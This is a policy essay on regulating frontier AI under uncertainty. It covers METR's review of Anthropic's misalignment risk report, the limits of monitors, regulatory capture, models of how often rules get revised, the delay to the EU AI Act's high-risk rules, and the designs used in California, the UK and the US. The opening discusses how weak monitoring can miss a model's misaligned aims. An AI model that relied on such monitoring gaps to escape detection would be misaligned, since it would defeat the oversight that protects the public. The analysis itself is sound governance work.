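In October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that developers don't want. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would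 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for reassurance is worrying because it gets weaker with every new model. It also affects how regulators should interpret a monitor finding nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency, and a monitor that never raises a false alarm would detect it nine times in ten. If the monitor finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.4%. If the monitor would detect it only four times in ten, the chance falls only to 13%. Relaxing a rule because no alarm had sounded would be reasonable in the first case and reckless in the second, and METR's doubts suggest that regulators don't know which case they are in.

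### Dependence, capture and powerlessness

Critics of monitoring bodies say that they know only what companies tell them. Most of the evidence above supports this. The EU's best-equipped regulator works mainly from companies' documents, and METR had to leave out examples that Anthropic wouldn't publish, as it did in its separate assessment of AI research at the company. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about training compute and test results.

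Legal powers help with this, because a company can be fined for hiding a document from the AI Office but risks only embarrassment if it hides one from the UK institute. But an agency has to know what to ask for, so it needs sources that the developer doesn't control. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Victims may be the best source, because they can report a break-in without the developer's permission. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asks the Commission in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* to protect outsiders who give it information in cases about AI systems. Requiring developers to keep full execution traces of risky tests, and to hand them over on demand, would also have quickly settled what happened at Hugging Face.

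Capture is a subtler risk. An institute that tests models by invitation may soften its findings so that it is invited again. It also hires from the small group of people who understand these models, many of whom have worked for the developers or would like to. The AI Office has a different conflict of interest, since it both promotes and polices European AI. METR depends on companies for access but still published a harsh review, which is some evidence that such dependence doesn't always soften findings. Public bodies could follow METR's example by publishing their findings by default and letting outside experts, such as the EU's scientific panel, judge the same evidence. A few harsh reports can't rule out capture, though, because outsiders can't tell which findings a body softened or never published.

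CAISI's record suggests that a monitoring body can be useful without formal powers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that it had fixed them within one business day. A regulator with formal powers probably could not have got a correction so fast, but OpenAI wanted to fix these flaws because they threatened its own customers. In late May 2026, OpenAI had both the information and the power to stop its own test, and let it run. Voluntary monitoring works where a developer's interests match the public's, as they do in much ordinary security work. Where they conflict, as when stopping would delay a model or help a competitor, somebody outside the company needs the authority to make it stop. Of the five bodies, only the EU's AI Office comes close to having that authority, and lawyers dispute whether its power covers a model that no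 customer has used yet.

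## What flexible rules cost and when they are worth it

A monitoring body that misses some dangers may still be worth having if the alternative is a rule that nobody can change. To judge that, we need to estimate the benefits and drawbacks of being able to revise a rule.

### The value of being able to revise

The value of being able to revise a rule is the expected loss from the best rule that lawmakers could fix today, minus the expected loss from a rule that they change once they know the facts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that AI models will soon make a dangerous jump in ability, and lawmakers can choose between a light rule and a strict one.

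| Rule | Loss without a jump (70%) | Loss with a jump (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, fixed | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Strict, fixed | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| Light, then strict as soon as a jump happens | 0 | 20 | 6 |

The strict rule leads to a loss of 10 if there is no jump, because companies comply unnecessarily, and a loss of 20 if there is one, because the rule prevents most but not all of the harm. If nobody can change the rule later, the strict rule is the better choice. Perfect revision reduces the expected loss from 13 to 6, so being able to revise is worth 7.

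Real agencies are less than perfect. Let q be the chance that the agency tightens the rule after a jump, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm and tightens without one. Let c be the cost of running the agency, plus whatever companies lose because the rule might change. The expected loss is then

0.3 × (100 − 80q) + 0.7 × 10f + c = 30 − 24q + 7f + c

Even if f and c are zero, the flexible rule beats the strict rule only if q is above 17/24, or about 0.71. With one false alarm in ten and a cost of 1, q has to be above 0.78. An agency that tightened after only half of all jumps would have an expected loss of 18, more than under the strict rule, so lawmakers would do better to pass the strict rule and not create the agency.

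A q of 0.71 is hard to reach. If a body notices, judges and acts correctly 80% of the time at each step, its q is about 0.51. To reach 0.71, each step would have to work about 89% of the time. Acting late has the same kind of effect as failing to act. An agency that always tightens the rules, but only after 30% of the avoidable harm has happened, does no better than one that tightens them at once in 70% of cases and never in the rest.

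Nobody knows that the chance of a jump is 30%, and the q an agency needs to beat the strict rule depends on it. If the chance is 20%, q has to be above 0.5, but if it is 50%, q has to be above about 0.88. Below about 11%, the light rule becomes the better fixed rule, and any agency that sometimes tightens after a jump improves on it, if we ignore false alarms and costs. Flexibility is worth most to lawmakers who can't decide between the two rules, and little to those who are nearly sure. The value of revision is highest when the chance of a jump is about 11%, where the two fixed rules are equally good, and it falls to 1 when the chance is 90%.

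### Starting strict instead

An agency can also start with the strict rule and relax it if no jump happens. If r is the chance that it relaxes when it should, and w the chance that it relaxes when it shouldn't, the expected loss is

13 − 7r + 24w + c

When w and c are zero, this agency does better than the fixed strict rule even if it seldom relaxes anything. The next table shows the same agency with each starting point, leaving out c.

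| How the agency behaves | Starts light | Starts strict |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes the rule | 30 | 13 |
| Makes half the changes it should, and no wrong ones | 18 | 9.5 |
| Makes 80% of the changes it should, and a wrong one 10% of the time | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| Makes 90% of the changes it should, and a wrong one 20% of the time | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| Makes every change it should, and no wrong ones | 6 | 6 |

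With these numbers, the light start is better only if the chance of a right change and the chance of a wrong one add up to more than 100%. It therefore suits an agency that changes its rules readily, because wrongly tightening costs 10 and wrongly relaxing costs 80. A slow agency should start strict. The European Commission seems slow, since it had not changed its training threshold after more than a year of discussion.

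A strict rule can suppress the evidence that it is unnecessary, a weakness of starting strict that the formula does not capture. If the law keeps a model off the market, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, gives an example from manufacturing. When casting metal parts was poorly understood, regulators made manufacturers add extra metal as a safety margin. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still there. The economists Warren and Wilkening note that regulation often outlives its usefulness, and that removing it from transport, power and communications often led to large gains in productivity. So r may be low in practice, and strict rules may stay for decades.

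The loss of 10 from an unnecessary strict rule may also be too small. If it were 30, the strict rule's expected loss would be 27, and an agency that started with a light rule would do better if it caught a little more than one jump in eight. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is about the size of this loss, since people who expect strict rules to prevent a lot of useful innovation would set it high.

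### What changeable rules cost companies

The cost c includes staff, but the larger part may fall on companies that can't plan. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company can spend 100 to build a medical AI product that will earn 130 if the rules stay light and 40 if they tighten, with a 30% chance that they tighten. If it invests now, its expected profit is 3. If it waits a year until the rules settle, it loses a tenth of its revenue to the delay but can invest only if the rules are light, so its expected profit is about 12. The company therefore waits, which delays the product for patients, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

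A limit on how far the agency can tighten would change that decision. If the company could count on earning at least 90 under the stricter rules, investing now would bring an expected profit of 18, and it would go ahead. It needs only some assurance about the worst case, not a fixed rule. This is an economic reason, in addition to the constitutional ones, for legislatures to set bounds on delegated power.

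The evidence on the costs of flexible rules is more anecdotal than measured. The IRGC report warns that the prospect of revision can discourage investment. One speaker, the engineer Granger Morgan, said that industry turned against adaptive rules for storing carbon dioxide underground because it thought they threatened the stability that business planning needs. Another, the political scientist Kenneth Oye, said that firms dislike variable rules partly because they expect them only to get tighter. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) adds that the rule of law also depends on some stability, and cites the law professor Aaron Nielson's argument that some "ossification" in regulation is good.

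Every scheduled revision also reopens the political fight. In 2012 the US government set fuel-economy targets for cars through 2025, with a review due halfway. Oil prices then collapsed, which weakened the case for the targets, and the IRGC's speakers expected a difficult review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided in January 2017 to keep the targets, reversed that decision in 2018 under a new president, and issued weaker standards with the transport department in 2020. Cheap oil may have justified a change, but the reversal seems to have had more to do with the new government than with oil prices, which changed much less between the two decisions. Carmakers need years to design an engine, so they had to predict an election result as well as fuel prices.

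### Why companies may not believe a deadline

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem that affects any government free to change its mind. Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the sensible choice. People can see this in advance, so they build despite the announcement. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best policy to announce is different from the best policy to carry out later. It can arise even if the government is well-meaning, well-informed and makes the best choice each time.

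A deadline for complying with AI rules can fail in the same way. Suppose preparing costs a company 3, and being unprepared when the rules start costs it 10. Preparing makes sense only if the company thinks the chance of the rules starting on time is above 30%. If most companies think the chance is lower, few will prepare. When the deadline arrives, the government will face an industry that isn't ready, and postponing will be the kindest option. The companies' doubts will have helped cause the delay.

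Economists' usual remedy is to limit the government's discretion. In *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, Marina Halac and Pierre Yared model a policymaker who is biased but better informed than the people setting the limits. The limits can apply to the policymaker's actions, such as the interest rate a central bank sets, or to the results, such as inflation. Limits on results work better only if the policymaker's information is precise enough. The best rule combines the two, allowing more freedom of action as long as the results are good. An AI regulator's information isn't precise, and "no catastrophe so far" is a poor measure of results, so the model seems to favour limits on actions, such as a range within which the regulator can set a threshold.

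### The delay of the EU's high-risk rules

The EU's rules on high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Companies were counting on technical standards to tell them how to comply. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council concluded that these delays could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. They moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products, delays of 16 and 12 months.

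The Commission had proposed a more adaptive schedule. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, the rules would have started after the Commission decided that companies had adequate support, such as standards. Companies would then have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. Without that decision, the rules would have started anyway in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products.

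This trigger tied the start of the rules to the tools that were missing. But it gave businesses a "moving target", according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, because the Commission could start the clock whenever it thought the tools were ready. Parliament's committees rejected the trigger by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports. They wanted predictability and legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Parliament and the Council both turned the latest possible dates into fixed ones.

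Fixing the start date at December 2027 probably did little to delay the rules for stand-alone systems. Under the Commission's plan, they would have started earlier only if the Commission had made its decision before June 2027, which was unlikely because most of the standards were still missing in October 2026. The fixed date gave companies about 16 months' notice instead of possibly six.

The Omnibus replaced one fixed date with new ones six days before the old date was due to take effect. Companies had known since November 2025 that a delay was likely, so for eight months they had to either pay to meet a deadline that might be postponed or bet that it would be. Legislators ask the Commission in the preamble to have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays, but they set no penalty if it doesn't. Companies know that if most of the standards are still missing in autumn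 2027, legislators will have the same reasons to postpone again.

The delay also affected companies unequally. Suppose two companies sell hiring tools to private employers. One spent €200,000 to comply by August 2026, and the other spent nothing. The first company's loss is manageable, at about €21,000 for spending the money 16 months early, assuming an 8% annual cost of capital, plus the cost of any work it must redo when the standards appear.

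The Act's exemption for older systems makes a bigger difference. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in the Omnibus. The second company therefore has until December 2027 to put its tool on the market, and it may then save the whole €200,000, though it would also have a reason not to improve the design.

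The Regulatory Review's *Uber and the Future of Regulation* (2018) observes that firms that have paid to comply may resist changes that spare newcomers the same expense. Some prepared companies may have opposed the delay to the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but banks, which are used to regulation and use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed it (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Perhaps few banks had finished preparing. Their duty to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot still began in August 2026.

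The delay also left the public with less protection. According to Machine Herald (2026), an automated news service, the campaign group Finance Watch warned that a biased AI model might refuse somebody a loan without that person ever knowing or having any recourse. The warning may be overstated, because existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but those laws are harder to use against a system whose maker doesn't yet have to document how it works.

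### Learning or retreat?

Supporters call the Omnibus a correction based on experience, while opponents call it a retreat. The European Consumer Organisation thought it would mainly benefit large technology companies, and 127 civil society groups and trade unions asked the Commission to drop it, according to Machine Herald. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises it from the other direction in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time.

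*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), a survey of American programmes, counts a programme as planned adaptation only if officials committed beforehand to reconsidering the rule and gathered new evidence for that review. The survey found that officials in some programmes changed rules without learning anything, while those in others learned a lot but left the rules unchanged.

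On this test, the delay was not planned adaptation. No clause in the original Act required anyone to check before August 2026 whether the standards were ready. The legislators had learned something about their own timetable, but they had no new evidence on whether hiring tools or credit-scoring systems were less dangerous than they had thought, or on whether the rules for them worked, since no company had yet had to comply. The delay wasn't clearly a retreat either, because the main duties survived. Postponement was a reasonable response to an avoidable planning mistake. If the 2024 Act had made the start date depend on the standards being ready, with a final date as a backstop, companies could have planned around that condition from the beginning instead of seeing it in 2025 as one more change.

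What happens to the duties themselves may be a better sign of whether the delay was worthwhile. If the Commission uses the extra time to test the high-risk requirements in sandboxes and then tightens or loosens them, the delay will have produced some learning. If it only asks for another postponement, the critics who called the delay a retreat will have been right.

### Rules that have kept learning

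Planned adaptation is rare. Four American presidents, from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton, told agencies to review their old rules, but only George H. W. Bush's 90-day exercise in 1992 left a public account of the results. McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives, including these reviews. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that a programme had happened or that it had changed anything important. Six of the dropped cases were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had kept them. Only five initiatives passed both tests, covering air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal feed.

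The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress ordered the EPA to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the evidence, and a committee of outside scientists checks it before officials consider changing a limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on fine particles, timed to inform the reviews. The results changed what the EPA measured as well as the limit. The EPA began with visible smoke, moved to particles smaller than 10 micrometres when studies linked small particles to disease, and then set a limit for those under 2.5. AI regulators may need to change their metric in the same way if training compute stops tracking capability.

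The EPA often missed the five-year deadline for its reviews and started several of them only after opponents sued and a court ordered it to proceed. The opponents could sue because Congress had set a deadline, whereas the EU's duty to update its compute threshold has none. The EPA's reviews loosened some limits and tightened others.

McCray and colleagues cite one set of estimates in which Clean Air Act rules produced about three-quarters of the measurable benefits of American regulation. Reducing fine particles accounted for roughly 90% of that share, or about two-thirds of the total.

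The aviation case has no fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident and studies near misses, but it can't change rules. Congress separated it from the transport department in a 1975 law, after cargo doors had failed in flight on DC-10 aircraft and critics accused officials of resisting the board's advice. By the time of the survey, the board had made more than 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them. That record is encouraging for other bodies that can only advise, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, although AI developers, unlike aircraft makers, don't have to grant access.

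All five programmes kept the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who change the rule. This partly protects against capture, because it is harder to pressure a scientist who has no say over the rule, and harder for an official to ignore a published assessment. In the three best-known programmes, the push to re-examine old rules also came from outside the agency. Agencies were unenthusiastic, and some officials told McCray and colleagues that doing so was a luxury their budgets couldn't cover. They also doubted whether it was fair to enforce a rule that might soon be gone, and feared looking weak. In the IRGC report, Oye adds that regulators worry that admitting a rule is uncertain will encourage demands for its repeal.

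It is more surprising that companies and campaigners didn't push for reviews, since both often think existing rules are wrong. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms would put up with a bad rule if it stayed the same, and that public-interest groups fear losing to richer opponents if they have to fight the same battle every few years. The Omnibus seems to bear out the groups' fear, since those that had won protections in 2024 were defending them again in 2025.

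Regular review also depends on steady funding. The nutrition programme reviewed its recommendations roughly every five years until its core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995. After that, it reviewed a nutrient only when someone could find enough sponsors.

These five cases show that planned adaptation is possible in high-stakes fields. They don't show how much better it is than a fixed rule, because nobody tested a fixed rule alongside them, and the survey was an informal search that may have missed other successes and failures. The Food and Drug Administration's monitoring of drugs already on sale qualified as planned adaptation, but it was so weak that Oye lists the crisis over the painkiller Vioxx among the failures of supposedly adaptive systems.

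Most American reviews have a narrower design than the air pollution programme. Bennear and Wiener (2021) found in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* that the federal government has almost always asked agencies to review their own rules one at a time. These reviews mostly check whether a rule is still relevant and what it costs. They are less useful for improving the rule or drawing lessons for other rules, and Bennear and Wiener recommend new institutions to do that across several agencies. The AI Act's yearly review has some of the same limits, since the Commission drafted the Act and now decides whether its lists need changing.

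### Building the power to act, and waiting

If agencies rarely get round to revising rules, one response is to invest heavily in their ability to do so before writing many rules. Winter and Bullock argue for this in *Radical Optionality: Governing Transformative AI Under Uncertainty*, which the Institute for Law & AI published in April 2026. They assume that AI could bring changes on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what its capabilities and risks will be, that it will need some government oversight because of its military uses, and that governments need years to build the capacity to provide it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being ready.

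In terms of the example, they want to start with light rules and raise q. Each ten-point rise in q reduces the expected loss by 2.4, and taxpayers, not AI companies, pay most of the cost. Their proposals include reporting and transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security at AI companies, and higher pay for government experts. They would postpone stricter rules because they think a law with details fixed too early becomes outdated. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

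Winter and Bullock's best evidence that such measures burden companies little is the reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that independent audits would cost companies more, though some leading developers have asked for them.

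Fear of future rules can be a burden in addition to compliance. The medical company in the earlier example had no forms to fill in, but it delayed its investment because it feared what the rules might become. A government that visibly prepares to regulate could create the same fear. Bullock (2026) replies that if AI progress leads the public to suddenly demand regulation, companies may be better off with a competent government that can target its response than with an ignorant one that panics. This would raise the company's worst-case earnings, which was what persuaded it to invest. Whether regulatory capacity deters or encourages investment therefore depends on which kind of government companies expect, and there is little evidence on that yet.

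Some critics expect the powers to grow. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators with new powers may imagine problems to use them on. They can't promise that nobody will abuse these powers, and they rely on elected politicians to oversee agencies, but politicians can themselves be the source of the problem. A reader who commented on Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and argued that this makes it hard to build an expert, independent staff.

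Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their plan because of this risk. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. But they see no complete solution, because in a real emergency a government might need to take the same steps quickly, such as shutting an AI company out of military supply chains. They argue that testing models and collecting reports are much harder to misuse this way. That seems right about testing, but reports on a company's security weaknesses could be quite useful to a government that wanted to pressure it.

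The Omnibus only partly supports the idea that powers always grow. It gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and the Commission new delegated powers, but it removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts, partly because the European Parliament and Council thought them unnecessary.

Other critics could object that the powers will go unused, and there is more evidence for this objection. The Commission has not changed its compute threshold, and six of the American review programmes in McCray and colleagues' survey seem never to have started. Winter and Bullock want governments to act "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", but they don't say what would make it clear. They mention rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, but don't propose a specific condition. Another reader of Bullock's article thought deciding when to use the option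 would be the harder problem.

Money for staff and testing mainly helps an agency notice a jump and judge it correctly. In the same example, if those two steps each worked 95% of the time but the agency acted on its conclusions only half the time, q would be about 0.45 and the expected loss about 19, still worse than the strict rule's 13. Raising the chance of action to 80% would bring the loss down to about 13, the same as under the strict rule. That chance depends less on the budget than on whether a law sets a deadline, names a condition or lets somebody sue.

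## Do the designs match what regulators say they believe?

The right design for a law depends partly on what lawmakers think they can foresee. Fixed schedules suit predictable trends, triggers tied to a named condition suit developments that people can describe but not date, agency discretion suits developments no one has imagined, and expiry dates suit rules that may not be needed. Public authorities have said a good deal about how far ahead they can see, so we can check whether they chose designs that fit those statements.

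Budget speeches, preambles and veto messages serve different purposes, and politicians rarely choose their words with regulatory design in mind. A gap between stated beliefs and regulatory powers is therefore a reason to look for an explanation, not proof of insincerity.

### The European Union

In Recital 111 of the 2024 AI Act, the legislators wrote that the training compute threshold "should be adjusted over time". They called compute "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, and limited that claim to the state of the art when the Act came into force. So they expected the threshold to go out of date and suspected that compute might also stop being a good measure of capability.

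Legislators expected the compute threshold to become wrong gradually, and the powers they gave the Commission fit this belief fairly well. The Commission can change the threshold and add benchmarks by delegated act, and it can designate a single model whatever its compute. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* sets out that the Commission can also update the criteria for designation by delegated act. The timing fits poorly. Legislators could have set a schedule, or a deadline for the Commission to decide, but they wrote "when necessary".

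The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has gone further than the recital. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in February 2025, she said that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. By her count, developers had released three new generations of models in just over a year. In May she made a similar forecast herself, telling the EU's annual budget conference that "we expect" AI to approach human reasoning "already next year". When negotiators settled the current budget, she said, "we thought" this would happen around 2050, so the expected date had moved up by more than two decades in about five years. She added that it was "simply impossible" to know where innovation would have taken Europe by 2034, when the next EU budget ends.

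According to *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* (2025), a LessWrong post that quotes the remark, it is best read as von der Leyen accepting experts' shorter timelines in general, not as her own forecast. That seems right, but accepting short timelines still has consequences for the design of a law. If a new generation of models appears about every five months, roughly a dozen will have come out between the Act's entry into force and the first full review in August 2029. The yearly check doesn't cover the rules on general-purpose models, and five years is a long time to leave those rules without a scheduled review for somebody who can't predict as far ahead as 2034.

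Von der Leyen did draw a conclusion about design, but it concerned the budget, which she said "will need to respond fast". The Commission's Digital Omnibus followed six months later. Its one adaptive element was a start date for the high-risk rules that depended on the standards being ready, and Parliament and the Council removed it. The Omnibus did not change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital laws, since it could change the number on its own. That preference was sensible, provided the Commission went on to use the power.

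In its first yearly review, in May 2026, the European Commission described the Act as "a flexible and future-proof legal instrument" that allows for "continuous monitoring and revision". The standard of evidence in the same report fits poorly with that description. To add a high-risk use, the Commission wants more than "technological novelty or public concern": it wants a demonstrable risk comparable to those of the uses already on the list. The harm can be potential rather than actual, but somebody still has to demonstrate it. This standard is better suited to a regulator who expects to see a danger well before it spreads than to one who thinks the next decade is impossible to foresee.

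During the 2025 consultation, a member state proposed considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure or compromise databases. Applying this standard, the Commission decided that various EU laws seemed to cover the risks and put the idea on its watch list. Two months after the report came out, the Hugging Face breach became public. The proposed ban wouldn't have prevented it, since OpenAI's models were not intended to be malware. But the Commission's evidence on incidents stopped at May 2025, so its judgement that existing law was sufficient concerned AI systems at least a generation older than those in use.

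### California

In his September 2024 *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three views on foresight. He wrote that AI was "still in its infancy", so "adaptability is critical". He said California needed rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", which assumes that trends are measurable. He also said the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to basing duties on a model's size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous and the public would get "a false sense of security".

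SB 1047 would have had a state agency set new compute thresholds every year. That is close to what someone who wants adaptability and trend analysis should ask for, yet Newsom's veto message doesn't mention it. Read charitably, he may have meant a different kind of adaptability. He mainly objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and an agency that could only adjust a compute threshold couldn't have fixed that.

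But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, doesn't fit this reading. It also ignores where a system is used, and it keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which only the legislature can change. By the veto message's criteria, the law is less adaptable than the vetoed bill and just as dependent on size. It is also much lighter, with mostly duties to publish and report, and that may have mattered more to the governor than adaptability.

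Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues urged lawmakers to allow for replacing a threshold's metric as well as its value. They also interpreted "empirical" evidence to include prediction as well as observed harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

In the findings of SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025), the legislature said that it wanted a law to "track the frontier" because the frontier is "rapidly evolving", but without burdening smaller companies behind it. The Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions fits this aim reasonably well, but it is slow because the department can only recommend changes.

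The law's design does not fit one of its later findings well. The legislature wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Nobody can say when that time will come, so the law needs a trigger for acting on the risk, or at least somebody to watch for it. Instead, the law requires the department to advise on keeping "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced ones. A dangerous model from a small company behind the frontier falls outside all three definitions. The department could still mention the problem in its report, but the law does not require it to.

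Companies write the part of the regulatory system that can change fastest. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities and its criteria for updating the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could relax one of its own thresholds before explaining why.

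This is a form of delegation, and it partly suits the belief that nobody in government can foresee what models will do. Developers are likely to notice an unforeseen ability first, and they can write a new safeguard without waiting for anyone. But this gives discretion to the companies that the law is supposed to restrain. The main check on them is the duty to give reasons, which no agency has to approve.

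New York's RAISE Act uses California's threshold and also leaves changes to the legislature, so the same criticisms apply. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, instead leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. This suits a figure that is expected to go out of date, because the government can amend the decree without the National Assembly.

### Britain and the American federal government

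In February 2024, the British government wrote in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that AI would eventually require legislation in every country, once understanding of the risks had matured. That July, a new government promised in the King's Speech to seek legislation on the most powerful models. By December 2026, Britain still had no statute on frontier AI.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length would grow eightfold in two years. A year later, the institute reported that models were getting harder to monitor.

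A trend like the one in cyber tasks could work well as a trigger for regulation. Parliament could make stricter duties begin when models can complete tasks of a certain length, and the institute already has the tests. Britain has perhaps the best-equipped public testing body of the five described earlier, so it is odd that no rule depends on its findings. The government said that legislation should wait for understanding, but it set no test for when there was enough, so it could wait indefinitely.

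*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, says people understand the inner workings of frontier systems poorly, so the behaviour of any particular system is hard to predict and its use in defence is limited. It also says AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan therefore favours research on how models work, regulatory sandboxes, and evaluations of national security risks by the federal testing centre, CAISI, and proposes steering federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules.

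These views are consistent, and building up knowledge before writing rules resembles the strategy that Winter and Bullock recommend. But Winter and Bullock also want compulsory reporting, so that the government doesn't depend on companies' goodwill for information. In December 2026 CAISI was still testing models by agreement, and the NSA could only ask OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. A government that thinks models are hard to predict has good reason to make sure it hears about surprises, so on this point the federal design falls short of what regulators say they believe.

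Officials in Brussels, Sacramento, London and Washington have all described AI as hard to predict. Brussels used this to justify a flexible law, Sacramento a veto followed by a lighter law, London no law yet, and Washington as little law as possible. So uncertainty doesn't determine the design. The design depends more on how officials weigh the harm of an unnecessary rule against the harm of a missing one, and they seldom state that comparison.

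### Four scenarios

Another check is to ask what each system could do in four scenarios. In the first, growth is steady, and the compute used to train the largest models keeps increasing four- to fivefold a year. In the second, progress stalls and the best scores stay flat for two years. In the third, a model gains an ability within weeks that experts consider dangerous. In the fourth, compute stops being a good proxy for capability because somebody trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best ones.

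| Scenario | System | Who could act | By what power | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | EU | Commission | Raise the threshold by delegated act | 4 to 7 months |
| Steady growth | California | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | New statute | January 2028 |
| Steady growth | UK and US federal | Nobody | No threshold to raise | Not applicable |
| Stall | EU | Commission | Remove high-risk uses, or raise the threshold, by delegated act | 4 to 7 months |
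| Stall | California | Legislature | Amend or repeal SB 53 | January 2028 |
| Stall | UK and US federal | Nobody | No frontier statute to relax | Not applicable |
| Sudden jump | EU | AI Office and Commission | Demand information, test the model, restrict it | Weeks to ask questions, months to open a case |
| Sudden jump | California | Legislature | Urgency statute, with a two-thirds vote | Weeks, if the votes are there |
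| Sudden jump | UK | Parliament | Emergency statute | Days, at the fastest |
| Sudden jump | US federal | President | Executive order, within powers that Congress has already granted | Days for the order, months for a binding rule |
| Failed proxy | EU | Commission, perhaps after a scientific panel alert | Designate the model | No fixed time |
| Failed proxy | California | Legislature | New definition | January 2028, or sooner by urgency statute |
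| Failed proxy | UK and US federal | Testing bodies | Test the model anyway, if its developer agrees | Before release |

The times for delegated acts run from the Commission's decision to act and assume a month for consulting experts and the public, then three to six months for Parliament and the Council to object. The California dates assume that legislators pass an ordinary bill in 2027.

The EU's legislators planned for steady growth, and the Commission is the only body in the table that could respond within a few months. But the largest training runs would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 while its act went through, so it would have to set its threshold ahead of the trend. California would respond later, but the delay would matter less because its threshold is ten times higher and brings lighter duties for most of the companies it covers.

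If the most advanced AI models stopped improving, the laws in all four systems would stay in place until somebody acted, because none has a frontier rule that lapses by itself. The EU Act also measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, so as other developers caught up, its systemic-risk class would keep growing even though no model had become more dangerous.

The Commission couldn't easily solve this by raising the number, because the extra models would still meet the definition. A developer can ask the Commission to reassess whether its designated model still presents systemic risk, but that works for one model at a time. A definition based on a fixed level of ability would have the opposite weakness, because it would soon cover almost everyone under steady growth.

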